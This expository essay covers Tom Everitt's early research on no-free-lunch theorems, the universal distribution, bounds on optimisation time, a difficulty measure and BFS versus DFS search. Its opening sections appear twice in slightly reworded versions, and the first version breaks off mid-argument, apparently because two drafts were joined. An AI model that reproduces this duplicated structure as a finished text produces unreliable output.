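# Tom Everitt's early work on no free lunch and search, 2013 to 2015

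## The no-free-lunch theorems and the case for favouring simple functions

Tom Everitt is a computer scientist known mainly for research on AI safety. In his first papers, from 2013 to 2015, he studied the older question of when one search method can beat another. In 2013 he was finishing a thesis in the mathematics department of Stockholm University. His co-authors on the first paper were Tor Lattimore, who was at the University of Alberta by 2014, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

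Everitt's thesis, *Universal Induction and Optimisation* (2013), applied Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction to finding the maximum of an unknown function. The theory, called universal induction, assigns some weight in advance to every computable explanation of the data, and more to simpler ones. Everitt concluded that it escapes the classical no-free-lunch theorems but "does not work nearly as well in optimisation as in sequence prediction".

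*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a strong guarantee for sequence prediction. Suppose a program of K bits generates an infinite sequence, and at each step we record how far the predictor's probability for the correct next symbol falls below 1. The sum of these shortfalls is at most K ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit program, however many symbols are predicted. No guarantee this strong was expected for optimisation, but Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that a preference for simple functions gives some methods a limited advantage.

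### When every optimiser ties

In finite black-box optimisation, the task is to find the largest value of a function f when the only way to learn about f is to try points. The points form a finite search space X, and the values come from a finite set Y. An optimiser is a rule that picks the next untried point based on the points and values seen so far. Its optimisation time is the number of evaluations of f it needs to find a maximum, ignoring any computation between evaluations. In Everitt and colleagues' example of drug design, each point is a mix of chemicals, its value is the chance of recovery, and each evaluation is an expensive experiment. Since an optimiser never repeats a point, its optimisation time cannot exceed the size of X.

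Comparing two optimisers also requires a probability distribution over the functions to be optimised. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if all functions from X to Y are equally likely, all optimisers perform equally well on average. Under this uniform distribution, the value at each point is an independent draw, so the values already seen carry no information about the rest. A method that moves towards high values therefore finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards low values.

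No free lunch holds under a weaker condition than uniformity, which Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint identified exactly in 2004. Two functions belong to the same group if they take each value the same number of times, so that one is a rearrangement of the other. A distribution is block uniform if all functions in the same group have equal probability, though probabilities may differ between groups. No free lunch holds for all performance measures at once if and only if the distribution is block uniform.

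One direction of the proof is a counting argument. A deterministic optimiser finds a different list of values for each function in a group, because the list and the optimiser's rule together determine the function. There are as many orderings of the values as functions in the group, so every optimiser produces every ordering once. If the functions are equally likely, so are the orderings, and no optimiser can outperform another. For the other direction, if a function and its rearrangement have different probabilities, then two fixed search orders, one a matching rearrangement of the other, produce the same list of values with different probabilities. The two search orders therefore differ on some performance measure.

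Three points are enough to show this. There are three needle-in-a-haystack functions on them, each of which is 1 at one point (the needle) and 0 at the other two. If the needle is equally likely to be at any point, every search order finds it on the first, second or third probe with probability 1/3 each, for an average of 2 probes. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an order that starts with the most likely point needs 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75 probes on average. An order that leaves that point until last needs 1/2 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 2.25. There is a free lunch because the three functions belong to one group but no longer have equal probability, and the best order saves an average of a quarter of a probe over blind search.

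The "only if" means that when block uniformity fails, the optimisers differ on some performance measure, though not necessarily the one a practitioner cares about. They can still tie on a particular measure.

### A prior over programs

The 2014 paper uses a measure of simplicity to replace the uniform distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the function's table of values when run on a fixed reference machine with X and Y as input. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) illustrate the idea with strings in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. The phrase "one million ones" describes a string of a million 1s, while a record of a million coin tosses probably has no description much shorter than itself.

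Most functions resemble a series of coin tosses, so a function drawn from a uniform distribution will almost always look like noise. On a search space of 1,000 points with values 0 and 1, there are 2^1000 functions but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one function in a thousand can therefore have a complexity below 990 bits.

The universal distribution, written m, gives each function the probability

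m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f)),

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A function whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's is 1,024 times as likely. There is a second way to arrive at m. Toss a fair coin to fill the input tape of a universal machine, one bit per toss. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of length L is 2^(−L). Add up these chances for all the programs that output f, and the total agrees with m(f) up to a constant factor. (The construction requires that no program be the opening stretch of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends.)

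Everitt and colleagues defend m on three grounds. First, they consider its assumptions weak. If an unknown computer program generated the target function, then choosing the program by coin tosses is a natural way to express ignorance about it, and many people believe that the universe is computable. Second, they note that m shifts weight from random functions to structured ones without favouring any particular class of structured functions. Third, they argue that m agrees with Occam's razor. If a simple polynomial predicts the first hundred observations, most people would expect the unseen points to lie on it too, and reasoning from m leads to the same expectation.

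Lattimore and Hutter had already made this case for supervised learning, where an algorithm sees some labelled items and must label the rest. If there are two possible labels and all labellings are equally likely, every algorithm gets half the unseen items wrong on average. They thought this premise absurd, because under a uniform prior over sky colours, green is as likely as blue tomorrow even after a thousand years of blue skies. They proved that under Solomonoff's prior, some algorithm errs less than half the time, provided the set of items is large enough and the number of unseen ones stays fixed.

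In the proof, the whole advantage comes from one very simple function, the labelling that is 1 everywhere. The algorithm answers 1 on every unseen item whenever all the training labels are 1. The all-1 labelling has a short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the probability however many items there are. The labellings that match it on the training items and then deviate are few, and their share shrinks towards zero. On all other labellings, the algorithm can score at least 50 per cent by always answering 0 or always answering 1. Lattimore and Hutter called the proposition "extremely weak", and doubted that even the best algorithm would do well under this prior without well-chosen training data. Their only comment on optimisation was that it is more complex, because the searcher's choices affect what it observes next.

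### What the prior takes for granted

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that this line of work does not refute the theorems. Lattimore and Hutter, he writes, assume a particular prior and then find differences between algorithms under that prior, which is consistent with the theorems. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for showing that an optimiser's performance depends on how well the optimiser matches the distribution of problems, and never meant it as a belief about the world. Formally, performance is an inner product of two vectors, one describing the algorithm and the other the distribution. It is therefore not enough to reply that real problems are not uniformly distributed, because they could be non-uniform in a way that favours somebody else's method.

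Everitt also has a theorem that averages over distributions instead of functions, and under this average all search algorithms again perform equally well. In the three-needle example, suppose the probability of 1/2 is equally likely to be on any of the three points. Any fixed search order then takes an average of 1.75, 2 or 2.25 probes, depending on which point has that probability, and the mean of these is 2.

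I find no good way round this for the claim that the assumptions behind m are weak, and finite search spaces make matters worse.

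## The no-free-lunch theorems and the case for favouring simple functions

Tom Everitt is a computer scientist known mainly for his research on AI safety. His first papers, from 2013 to 2015, dealt with the older question of when one search method can beat another. In 2013 he was finishing a thesis in the mathematics department of Stockholm University. He wrote the first paper with Tor Lattimore, who was at the University of Alberta by 2014, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

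The thesis *Universal Induction and Optimisation* (Everitt, 2013), presented on 21 March 2013, applies Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction to finding the maximum of an unknown function. Solomonoff's theory, called universal induction, gives every computable explanation of the data some weight in advance and gives simpler explanations more. Everitt concluded that universal induction escapes the classical no-free-lunch theorems but "does not work nearly as well in optimisation as in sequence prediction".

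When a program of K bits generates an infinite sequence, a universal predictor's probability for the correct next symbol may fall short of 1 at each step. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a bound of K ln 2 on the sum of these shortfalls. For a 100-bit program that is about 69, however long the sequence runs. This guarantee is hard to match in optimisation, where the searcher's choices also determine what it observes, and a finite set of points leaves less time to benefit from a good guess about the function. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that a preference for simple functions gives some methods a limited advantage.

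### When every optimiser ties

Finite black-box optimisation is the task of finding the largest value of a function f when the only way to learn about f is to evaluate it at chosen points. The points come from a finite search space X, and the values from a finite set Y. An optimiser is a rule that picks the next untried point, given the points and values seen so far. Its optimisation time is the number of function evaluations it makes until it finds a maximum, not counting any other computation. Since an optimiser never repeats a point, this number cannot exceed the size of X. In Everitt and colleagues' example of drug design, each point is a mix of chemicals, its value is the chance of recovery, and each evaluation is an expensive experiment.

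Comparing two optimisers also requires a probability distribution over the functions they might be used on. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if all functions from X to Y are equally likely, all optimisers perform equally well on average. This is because the value at each point is then an independent draw, so the values already seen give no information about the rest. A method that moves towards high values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards low values.

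No free lunch also holds for some non-uniform distributions, and Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint found the exact condition in 2004. Two functions belong to the same group if they take the same values equally often, so that each is a rearrangement of the other. A distribution is block uniform if it gives every function in a group the same probability, though that probability may differ between groups. No free lunch holds for all performance measures at once if and only if the distribution is block uniform.

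One direction of the proof is a counting argument. A deterministic optimiser run on every function in a group finds a different list of values for each, because the function can be reconstructed from the list and the optimiser's rule. There are exactly as many orderings of the values as functions in the group, so every optimiser produces every ordering once. If the functions are equally likely, so are the orderings, and no optimiser can do better than another. For the other direction, if a function and its rearrangement have different probabilities, then two fixed search orders, one a matching rearrangement of the other, produce the same list of values with different probabilities. The two search orders therefore differ on some performance measure.

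On three points, there are three needle-in-a-haystack functions, each of which is 1 at one point (the needle) and 0 at the other two. If the needle is equally likely to be at any point, every search order finds it on the first, second or third probe with probability 1/3 each, for an average of 2 probes. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an order that starts with the most likely point takes 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.75 probes on average. An order that leaves that point until last takes 1/2 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 2.25. There is a free lunch because the three functions are rearrangements of one another but no longer have equal probability. Starting with the most likely point saves a quarter of a probe on average compared with searching in random order.

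The "only if" means that when block uniformity fails, the optimisers differ on at least one performance measure. They may still tie on others, including the one a practitioner cares about.

### A prior over programs

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of simplicity, to replace the uniform distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the function's table of values on a fixed reference machine, given X and Y as input. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with strings. The phrase "one million ones" describes a string of a million 1s, while a record of a million coin tosses probably has no description much shorter than itself.

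Most functions look like the results of random coin tosses. On a search space of 1,000 points with values 0 and 1, there are 2^1000 functions but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand can have a complexity below 990 bits. A uniform distribution over functions therefore puts almost all its probability on functions that look like noise.

The universal distribution, written m, gives each function the probability

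m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f)),

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A function whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's is 1,024 times as likely. There is a second way to arrive at m. Toss a fair coin to fill the input tape of a universal machine, one bit per toss. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of length L is 2^(−L). Add up these chances for all the programs that output f, and the total agrees with m(f) up to a constant factor. (The construction requires that no program be the opening stretch of another, so that it is always clear where a program ends.)

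Everitt and colleagues give three arguments for m. First, they say its assumptions are weak. Many people hold that the universe is computable, and if an unknown computer program generated the target function, choosing the program by coin tosses is a natural way to express ignorance about it. Second, m shifts weight from random functions to structured ones without singling out any class of structured functions. Third, they argue that m agrees with Occam's razor. If a simple polynomial predicts the first hundred observations, it is common sense to expect the unseen points to lie on it too, and m gives that continuation more weight.

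Lattimore and Hutter had already made this case for supervised learning, where the task is to label unseen items after seeing labelled examples. With two labels and a uniform prior over labellings, every algorithm gets half the unseen items wrong on average. They thought a uniform prior ran against all intuition because, after a thousand years of blue skies, it would still make a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow. They proved that under Solomonoff's prior, some algorithm errs less than half the time, provided the set of items is large enough and the number of unseen items stays fixed.

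The whole gain in that proof comes from one very simple function, the labelling that is 1 everywhere. Whenever all the training labels are 1, the algorithm answers 1 on every unseen item. The all-1 labelling has a short program, so it keeps at least a fixed share of the probability however many items there are. Few labellings match it on the training items and then deviate, and their share shrinks towards zero. In all other cases, the algorithm can get at least 50 per cent right by always answering 0 or always answering 1. Lattimore and Hutter themselves called the proposition "extremely weak", and doubted that even the best algorithm would do well under this prior without good training data.

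### What the prior takes for granted

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that this line of work does not refute the theorems. He writes that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior and then find differences between algorithms under that prior, which is consistent with the theorems. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for showing that performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the distribution of problems, not as a belief about the world. Formally, performance is an inner product of two vectors, one describing the algorithm and the other the distribution. Pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed is therefore not enough to justify a particular method, because their distribution could favour a different one.

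Everitt also has a theorem showing that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over distributions instead of functions. In the needle example, suppose the point with probability 1/2 is equally likely to be any of the three. A fixed search order then takes an average of 1.75, 2 or 2.25 probes, depending on which point that is, and the mean of these is 2.

This counts against the claim that the assumptions are weak, especially when the search space is finite. A program can compute any function from one finite set to another by listing its values, so assuming that a program generated the target rules nothing out. The substantive assumption is that coin tosses chose the program. A uniform prior over functions and a uniform prior over programs both express indifference, but over different things, and a computable universe would not by itself settle how likely each program is.

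For infinite sequences, computability is a real restriction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes two things a universal predictor might offer. It might succeed whatever process generates the data, or it might do at least as well as any other predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that success on all computable processes still requires the inductive assumption that nature produces only computable data. The second aim is more modest, since people can build only computable predictors and a universal predictor need only match those. But an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 creates a problem for this aim too. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that it never learns by choosing, at each step, a next symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A method that matches every computable predictor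 must therefore be incomputable, so people could not build it. The same problem arises in search, where the best possible optimiser for m is also incomputable.

Some no-free-lunch results do not involve a prior, so a better prior cannot remove them. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) shows that for every method a learner might use to predict the next bit of an infinite sequence, another method succeeds somewhere the first fails. This remains true when both the learner and nature must be computable.

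Whether m favours no particular class of functions depends on the choice of reference machine, which its definition leaves open. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Hibbard showed how to rig a measure of intelligence that weights environments by 2^(−K). For any chosen environment, one can build a universal machine that outputs that environment when given the one-bit program "1", never halts on programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1, and runs whatever follows n + 1 zeros as an ordinary universal machine would. The chosen environment then has complexity 1 and weight 1/2, and all the others together weigh less than 2^(−n). The same trick works on m. With n = 10, the rigged machine can give any target function on a given search space, even one that looks like pure noise, more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. Hibbard's remedy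 was to base the machine on an ordinary numerical programming language, because such languages already suit the physical world. That is sensible, but it brings in domain knowledge that a universal prior was supposed to do without.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that a predictor can lengthen a short sequence by adding all its earlier knowledge to the front. They concede that the constants in their results may make the method optimal only in the long run, which a search over a finite space may never reach.

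The appeal to Occam's razor has a related problem, and Hutter has changed his position on it. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider functions from the set {0, …, 18} to itself, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, fits these observations, but so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19, which gives f(0) = 9. The 19^16 functions that fit are split evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). Past success with simple guesses cannot settle the choice, because learning which guesses tend to succeed is itself a learning problem with its own no-free-lunch theorem. Simplicity is also "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have", because any prior favours simplicity in some description language.

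*Occam* may therefore be the wrong name for this preference. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports no known theorem that ties the complexity of individual models to how well they generalise, and treats the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) is more optimistic. It takes Lattimore and Hutter to have shown that a preference for low complexity suffices for learning on low-complexity data, but this assumes that the data have low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a relative version of Solomonoff's prior, which favours programs that are short for someone with access to all the information already available. For example, *Hamlet* is a long text, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title to identify it. They prove that a rival predictor can outperform this version only to the extent that the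 rival's code already contains information about the data.

One can defend m without relying on intuitions about simplicity, because m never rules out a computable alternative. For every computable distribution P there is a constant c greater than 0 such that m(f) is at least c · P(f), for every function f and every search space. The constant is roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of a program for P. The uniform distribution lacks this property. But every reference machine yields a prior with the same guarantee, so the guarantee cannot help anyone choose between machines. Because the uniform distribution is itself computable, m also assigns a fixed share of its probability to noise, however large the search space grows.

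The constant also gives a much weaker guarantee for search than for prediction. Sterkenburg scores predictors by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a constant factor in the probability becomes a fixed amount added to the loss. If P has a 20-bit program, a predictor that uses m instead of P loses about 20 bits in total, however long the sequence. Optimisation time isn't measured on a logarithmic scale, so the constant remains a factor. An optimiser's average time under P is at most 1/c times its average time under m, and for 20 bits that factor is about a million. Since no search can take more steps than there are points in X, this bound is uninformative unless the average time under m is below a millionth of the number of points.

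## How large the free lunch is under the universal distribution

Before Everitt and his co-authors, Streeter (2003) had shown in *Two Broad Classes of Functions* that no free lunch fails under the universal distribution m. The proof applies to any search space that has a function h with a program of fewer bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to rearrange h's values. If h has a program of k bits, its probability is at least 2^(−k), so at most 2^k functions can be as likely as h. No free lunch would require every rearrangement of h to be equally likely, but there are more than 2^k of them.

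A function that alternates between 0 and 1 over 65,536 points easily meets the condition. It has more than 2^65,000 rearrangements, and Streeter puts the length of a program that computes it at tens of bytes.

Streeter acknowledged that he had not shown that any algorithm beats random search, or that algorithms differ on a performance measure people would normally use. The first is easy to show. Random search amounts to drawing a deterministic optimiser at random, so its expected score is the mean over all deterministic optimisers, and if any two of their scores differ, at least one beats the mean. The second takes more work. Everitt and colleagues showed it for optimisation time, and they also replaced the condition on h with one on the size of the search space alone.

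### Two needles with different probabilities

Theorem 15 of the 2014 paper states that there is a free lunch under m whenever the search space exceeds a size that depends only on the reference machine. The proof compares two needle-in-a-haystack functions.

Let f have its needle at the first point of X. The program "output 1, then 0 for every other point" describes f completely. It receives X as input, so it does not need to store the number of points. The complexity of f is therefore at most a constant c_f, however large X is.

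Some other needle function must be more complex. There are |X| needle functions, and each needs its own program. Since no program can be a prefix of another, at most |X|/2 programs can have log₂|X| − 1 bits or fewer. With 1,024 points, at most 512 programs have 9 bits or fewer, so at least 512 needle functions need 10 bits or more. Let g be a needle function whose shortest program is longer than log₂|X| − 1 bits.

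Once |X| exceeds 2^(c_f + 1), g is more complex than f, and m gives g a lower probability. But f and g both take the value 1 once and the value 0 everywhere else, so a block uniform distribution would make them equally likely. So m is not block uniform, and there is a free lunch on some performance measure. If c_f were 20 bits, a space of about 2.1 million points would be large enough.

Theorem 16 gives the same result for optimisation time. A difference in probability between two functions is not enough to prove this, because many functions can have a maximum at the same point. The argument instead uses an optimiser that has evaluated almost the whole space and seen only zeros. The few points left are the first point of X and some points whose positions have no short description. A maximum is more likely at the first point than at any one of the others, so trying the first point next does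 better on average than leaving it until later.

The gain in this proof is less than one probe. As worded, the theorem makes the required size depend only on the reference machine, but the bound in the proof grows with the size of Y, the set of possible values, so the argument as written works only when Y is fixed.

Joyce (2016), in *Optimisation and Bayesian Optimality*, took the paper to show that the free lunch is small and that the algorithm obtaining it is not computable. The best possible optimiser for the universal distribution m is incomputable, but a computable rule can also gain something. When the function values are 0 and 1, one such rule follows random search unless two points remain, one of them is the first point of X, and every value so far is 0. In that case it tries the first point next. On n points this saves (p − r)/n probes on average, where p is the probability of f,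 the needle function with its 1 at the first point, and r is the average probability of the other needle functions. Since p stays above a fixed constant while r is at most 1/(n − 1), the saving is positive for large n, but it is always less than 1/n of a probe.

### Why the search time still grows with the space

Theorem 18 limits what any computable optimiser can achieve. A program can simulate a given optimiser on every function from X to Y and output one on which the optimiser does worst. When performance is measured by optimisation time, the optimiser finds that function's maximum only on its last probe. Such a function always exists, because for every possible list of values there is a function on which the optimiser produces that list.

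The program consists of a's code and a fixed amount of code for the simulation. It takes X and Y as input, so it does not get longer as they grow. The worst function therefore has bounded complexity, and m gives it at least some fixed probability c_a. A function with probability c_a on which the search takes |X| probes adds c_a · |X| to the average, so

average optimisation time of a under m ≥ c_a · |X|.

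For an optimiser that tries the points in order, the worst function has its needle at the last point. For a more elaborate optimiser, the program could take extremely long to find the worst function. With two possible values and 1,000 points, it would have to simulate the optimiser on 2^1000 functions. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the function still counts as simple. Everitt and colleagues adapted this argument from a known result that, under the universal distribution, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time.

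They warn against reading too much into the bound, because c_a may be tiny. For an optimiser with a 100-bit description, they put c_a at about 2^(−100), or 8 × 10^(−31), and the code for the simulation would make it smaller still. Every search takes at least one probe, so the bound is uninformative until |X| exceeds 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30 points. With 2^120 points, or about 10^36, the bound implies only that the search takes at least about a million probes on average, which would still be a very efficient search.

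Theorem 18 does not cover incomputable optimisers, because they have no code to simulate. No function of bounded complexity could defeat all of them either. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (Dingle, 2022) shows that on a simple set of points, the maximum of a simple function is also simple, because "the point where f is largest" describes it. Suppose f has a complexity of 20 bits and the extra instruction takes 10. At most 2^30 points, about a billion, have a complexity of 30 bits or less, even if the search space has 2^100. An optimiser that tried points in order of complexity would find the maximum among those billion. That order is incomputable, but a theorem about all optimisers would have to cover this one too.

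Theorem 22 therefore uses functions whose complexity grows with the search space, and needle functions are enough. On three points, finding a needle that was equally likely to be anywhere took 2 probes on average. On |X| points the average is (|X| + 1)/2, whatever the search order, because each zero rules out only the point probed. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the same figure for the lowest average number of probes that a randomised method can guarantee for every needle position.

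A preference for simplicity cannot make needle functions negligible. To specify one, a program needs a fixed number of bits to say that it is a needle function and at most about log₂|X| bits for the position. On 2^20 points the position takes 20 bits, while a typical function with values 0 and 1 takes about a million. Each needle function thus has a probability of at least c/|X| for some constant c, and since there are |X| of them, together they keep a share of at least c on any search space. Every optimiser, computable or not, therefore satisfies

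average optimisation time under m ≥ c · (|X| + 1)/2.

No search takes more than |X| probes, so the average time grows in proportion to |X|. Optimisers could still differ enormously in speed. On a trillion points, an optimiser that averages |X|/2 probes needs 500 billion, and one that averages |X|/1,000,000 needs a million. Theorem 22 implies only that the ratio between two optimisers' average times is below 2/c. If c were 2^(−50), one optimiser could be about 2 × 10^15 times as fast as another.

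Everitt and colleagues describe the free lunch as quite small, "at least asymptotically". Their proofs guarantee only a saving of less than one probe but permit a constant factor that could be astronomical, so the actual size could be anywhere in between. Joyce reports a result from Everitt's thesis that the free lunch grows at most in proportion to a distribution's distance from block uniformity. This does not narrow the range much, because the universal distribution m is far from block uniform on large search spaces.

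### Easy to predict but hard to search

Needle functions are nearly as easy to predict as a function can be. Someone who predicts 0 at every one of a million points is right 999,999 times. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a bound that shows why simplicity is so useful for this kind of task. Suppose a rule has complexity K and we test it on n random training examples. With probability 1 − δ, its true error rate exceeds its training error by at most

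√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the excess is at most about 6 percentage points. "Always predict 0" is a simple rule, and a learner can trust it after a modest number of examples. But knowing the rule doesn't help an optimiser find the one point where it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues add that an optimiser must also choose between learning about the function and trying the point that currently looks best, which a pure predictor never has to do.

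Some simple functions mislead a searcher. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) describes taking a function on which moving towards high values works well and swapping its highest value with its lowest. The swap takes only a little extra code, so the new function is almost as simple as the original. Its maximum now sits among the low values, where a searcher that moves towards high values is unlikely to look, and a searcher that moves towards low values does well instead. McDermott concludes that the two methods perform equally well over the two functions together.

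McDermott also reports a more general result, the "almost no free lunch" theorem of 2002. For every function on which a method beats random search, there is another of similar complexity on which random search beats the method. He still thinks practitioners can usually ignore no free lunch, but he bases this on the structure of real problems. Neighbouring points tend to have more similar values than points chosen at random, which is called locality, and a point's value may correlate with its distance from the maximum. Either property gives a searcher some indication of where to look next, which a function does not provide merely by having a short program.

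### A measure of difficulty

The 2014 paper concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is not enough to measure difficulty and that a new criterion is needed, though it is unclear what this should look like. *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?* (Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, November 2014) proposed a measure that adds running time to program length.

Their optimisation problem consists of a formula for f, a list of constraints on x, and a grid spacing that sets the required precision. A program p solves the problem if it takes this description as input and outputs a point along with a proof that the point is a maximum, to within the precision. The difficulty of the problem is

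For a given problem, D is the minimum, over all programs p that solve it, of the length of p in bits plus log₂ of the number of steps p takes.

If no proof were required, a program could solve any problem by printing the answer. Alpcan and colleagues give the example of maximizing f(x) = 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, which "print 1" would solve. Proving that this answer is correct takes about ten lines. The derivative 6x + 1 is zero only at −1/6, so the maximum is either there or at an endpoint, and f(1) = 4 is larger than f(−1) = 2 and f(−1/6) = −1/12.

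They take the logarithm of the running time so that knowledge and work count in the same units. On a grid of N points, a program can try every point, which adds about log₂ N to D through the running time, or it can contain the position of the maximum from the start, which typically adds about the same amount through the program's length.

D is essentially Leonid Levin's earlier Kt complexity, applied to the solution given the problem. Levin's universal search runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, cites the standard result that this search succeeds within a constant times 2^Kt steps. D is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time a completely general solver would need.

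Alpcan and colleagues prove three upper bounds on D and one lower bound. Exhaustive search gives D ≤ k + log₂(N + C), where k is a constant and C is the number of steps needed to construct the grid. The proof assumes that each evaluation of f takes a fixed amount of time, so a function with a very long formula would need an extra term. Printing the shortest solution, including its proof, gives D ≤ k + the length of that solution. If some algorithm provably solves a whole class of problems, then D for each member is at most the sum of the logarithm of the algorithm's running time, twice the length of the proof that it works, a term for showing that the problem belongs to the class, and a constant.

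The lower bound comes from the time it takes to check a proof. Suppose a checker needs at most d · n^q steps for a proof of length n. It has to read the whole problem, because the last constraint might exclude the proposed point, so the proof for a long problem cannot be very short. The solver needs time to print that proof. If the problem's description is L bits long, then D ≥ (log₂ L − log₂ d)/q. With d = 1, q = 2 and a description of a million bits, D is at least about 10. If the grid has a trillion points, exhaustive search gives an upper bound of about 40 plus a constant. Each unit of D doubles the time for a general solver, so a gap of 30 between the bounds is a factor of about a billion in time.

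The earlier paper left open a question about black-box optimisation, which this measure does not answer because it assumes the solver can read the formula. Consider f(x) = exp(−100(x − 739,204)²) on the whole numbers from 1 to a million. It is 1 at 739,204 and practically 0 everywhere else. A black-box searcher who knows only that there is a spike somewhere needs about 500,000 probes on average. A solver that can read the formula finds the maximum at once and can prove it, since the exponent is never positive and is zero only at 739,204, so D is small. The only bound that ignores the formula comes from exhaustive search, and it depends on the size of the grid, so it does not distinguish a spike from a smooth hill. Alpcan and colleagues state that they study the open-box case, call the framework a first step, and leave practical ways of estimating D to future work.

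Silva comes closer to a criterion for black-box search. He studies program searches in which a candidate's score is the only information available about it. Each candidate has a number of fields, such as the choice of an operation or a register, and the coupling width is the largest number of fields that must change at once before the score changes. For one family of problems with k two-way choices and a coupling width of w, he proves that the lowest possible average number of queries is 1 + (k/w)(2^w − 1)/2. With 20 choices, this is 11 queries when w is 1, 63 when w is 5, and 524,288.5 when w is 20. The last figure equals (|X| + 1)/2 for a search space of 2^20 points, because a problem with every field coupled is a needle-in-a-haystack problem.

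Specifying the hidden choices takes about 20 bits in all three cases, so Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes problems whose search times differ by a factor of almost 50,000. Coupling width does distinguish them, but it depends on how one divides a candidate into fields. Silva's general lower bound also applies only to the worst case for a given width. He also shows how much the black-box restriction matters. In a related family where all k fields are coupled, a search by score again needs about 2^k/2 queries on average, but someone who looks at the first term of the target sequence can work out each hidden choice with a few arithmetic operations.

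## Predicting whether breadth-first or depth-first search will be faster

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that comparing search methods requires an assumption about which problems are likely. The universal distribution m assumes so little that Everitt and his co-authors could not tell how much faster one optimiser might be than another. His next comparison, *Analytical Results on the BFS vs. DFS Algorithm Selection Problem. Part I* (Everitt and Hutter, 2015), assumed much more: that a searcher knows how far away the goals are likely to be and how common they are at that distance. From this, Everitt and Hutter derived approximate average runtimes for breadth-first and depth-first search, the two most basic ways of searching a tree. A companion paper at the same conference dealt with graphs.

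Both methods start at one node and explore others until they find a goal. Breadth-first search (BFS) explores nodes in order of distance from the start. Depth-first search (DFS) follows one path as far as it can, then backtracks. The runtime is the number of nodes a method explores until it finds the first goal.

If the only goal in a 15-node binary tree with three levels below the root is the second node from the left on level 2, BFS explores the root, its two children and then two nodes on level 2, for a runtime of 5. DFS goes down the left side to the bottom, explores the two leaves there, then backs up and reaches the goal as its sixth node. If the goal is instead the second leaf from the left, BFS explores 9 nodes and DFS explores 5.

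DFS has a clear memory advantage over BFS, because it stores only the current path, while BFS may have to store a whole level of the tree. But iterative deepening, which repeats DFS with a growing depth limit, explores the levels in the same order as BFS and uses as little memory as DFS. It usually takes at most about twice as long as BFS. Runtime is therefore the main reason to prefer one order over the other.

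Earlier work gave limited help with this choice. Knuth's *Estimating the efficiency of backtrack programs* (1975) gave a method for estimating by hand how much work a backtracking program would do. In 2001 Richard Korf and colleagues analysed IDA*, a form of iterative deepening guided by estimates of the remaining distance. Everitt and Hutter classed both as worst-case analyses. In their model, BFS and DFS have the same worst case, because there may be no goal, in which case both must explore the whole tree. Researchers mostly used machine learning to pick an algorithm for a particular problem.

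Everitt and Hutter exaggerated, though, when they wrote that earlier studies had addressed only worst cases. *Depth first vs best first search new results* (1993) had already compared the expected number of nodes explored by two related methods on random trees. Unlike plain BFS and DFS, those methods use a cost function to guide the search.

### Goals on a single level

The simplest model is a complete binary tree of depth D, with 2^k nodes on level k. All goals are on one level, g, and each node there is a goal with probability p, independently of the others. Everitt and Hutter give the example of Rubik's cube, where most goals lie around one level, 17 moves from the start, give or take two.

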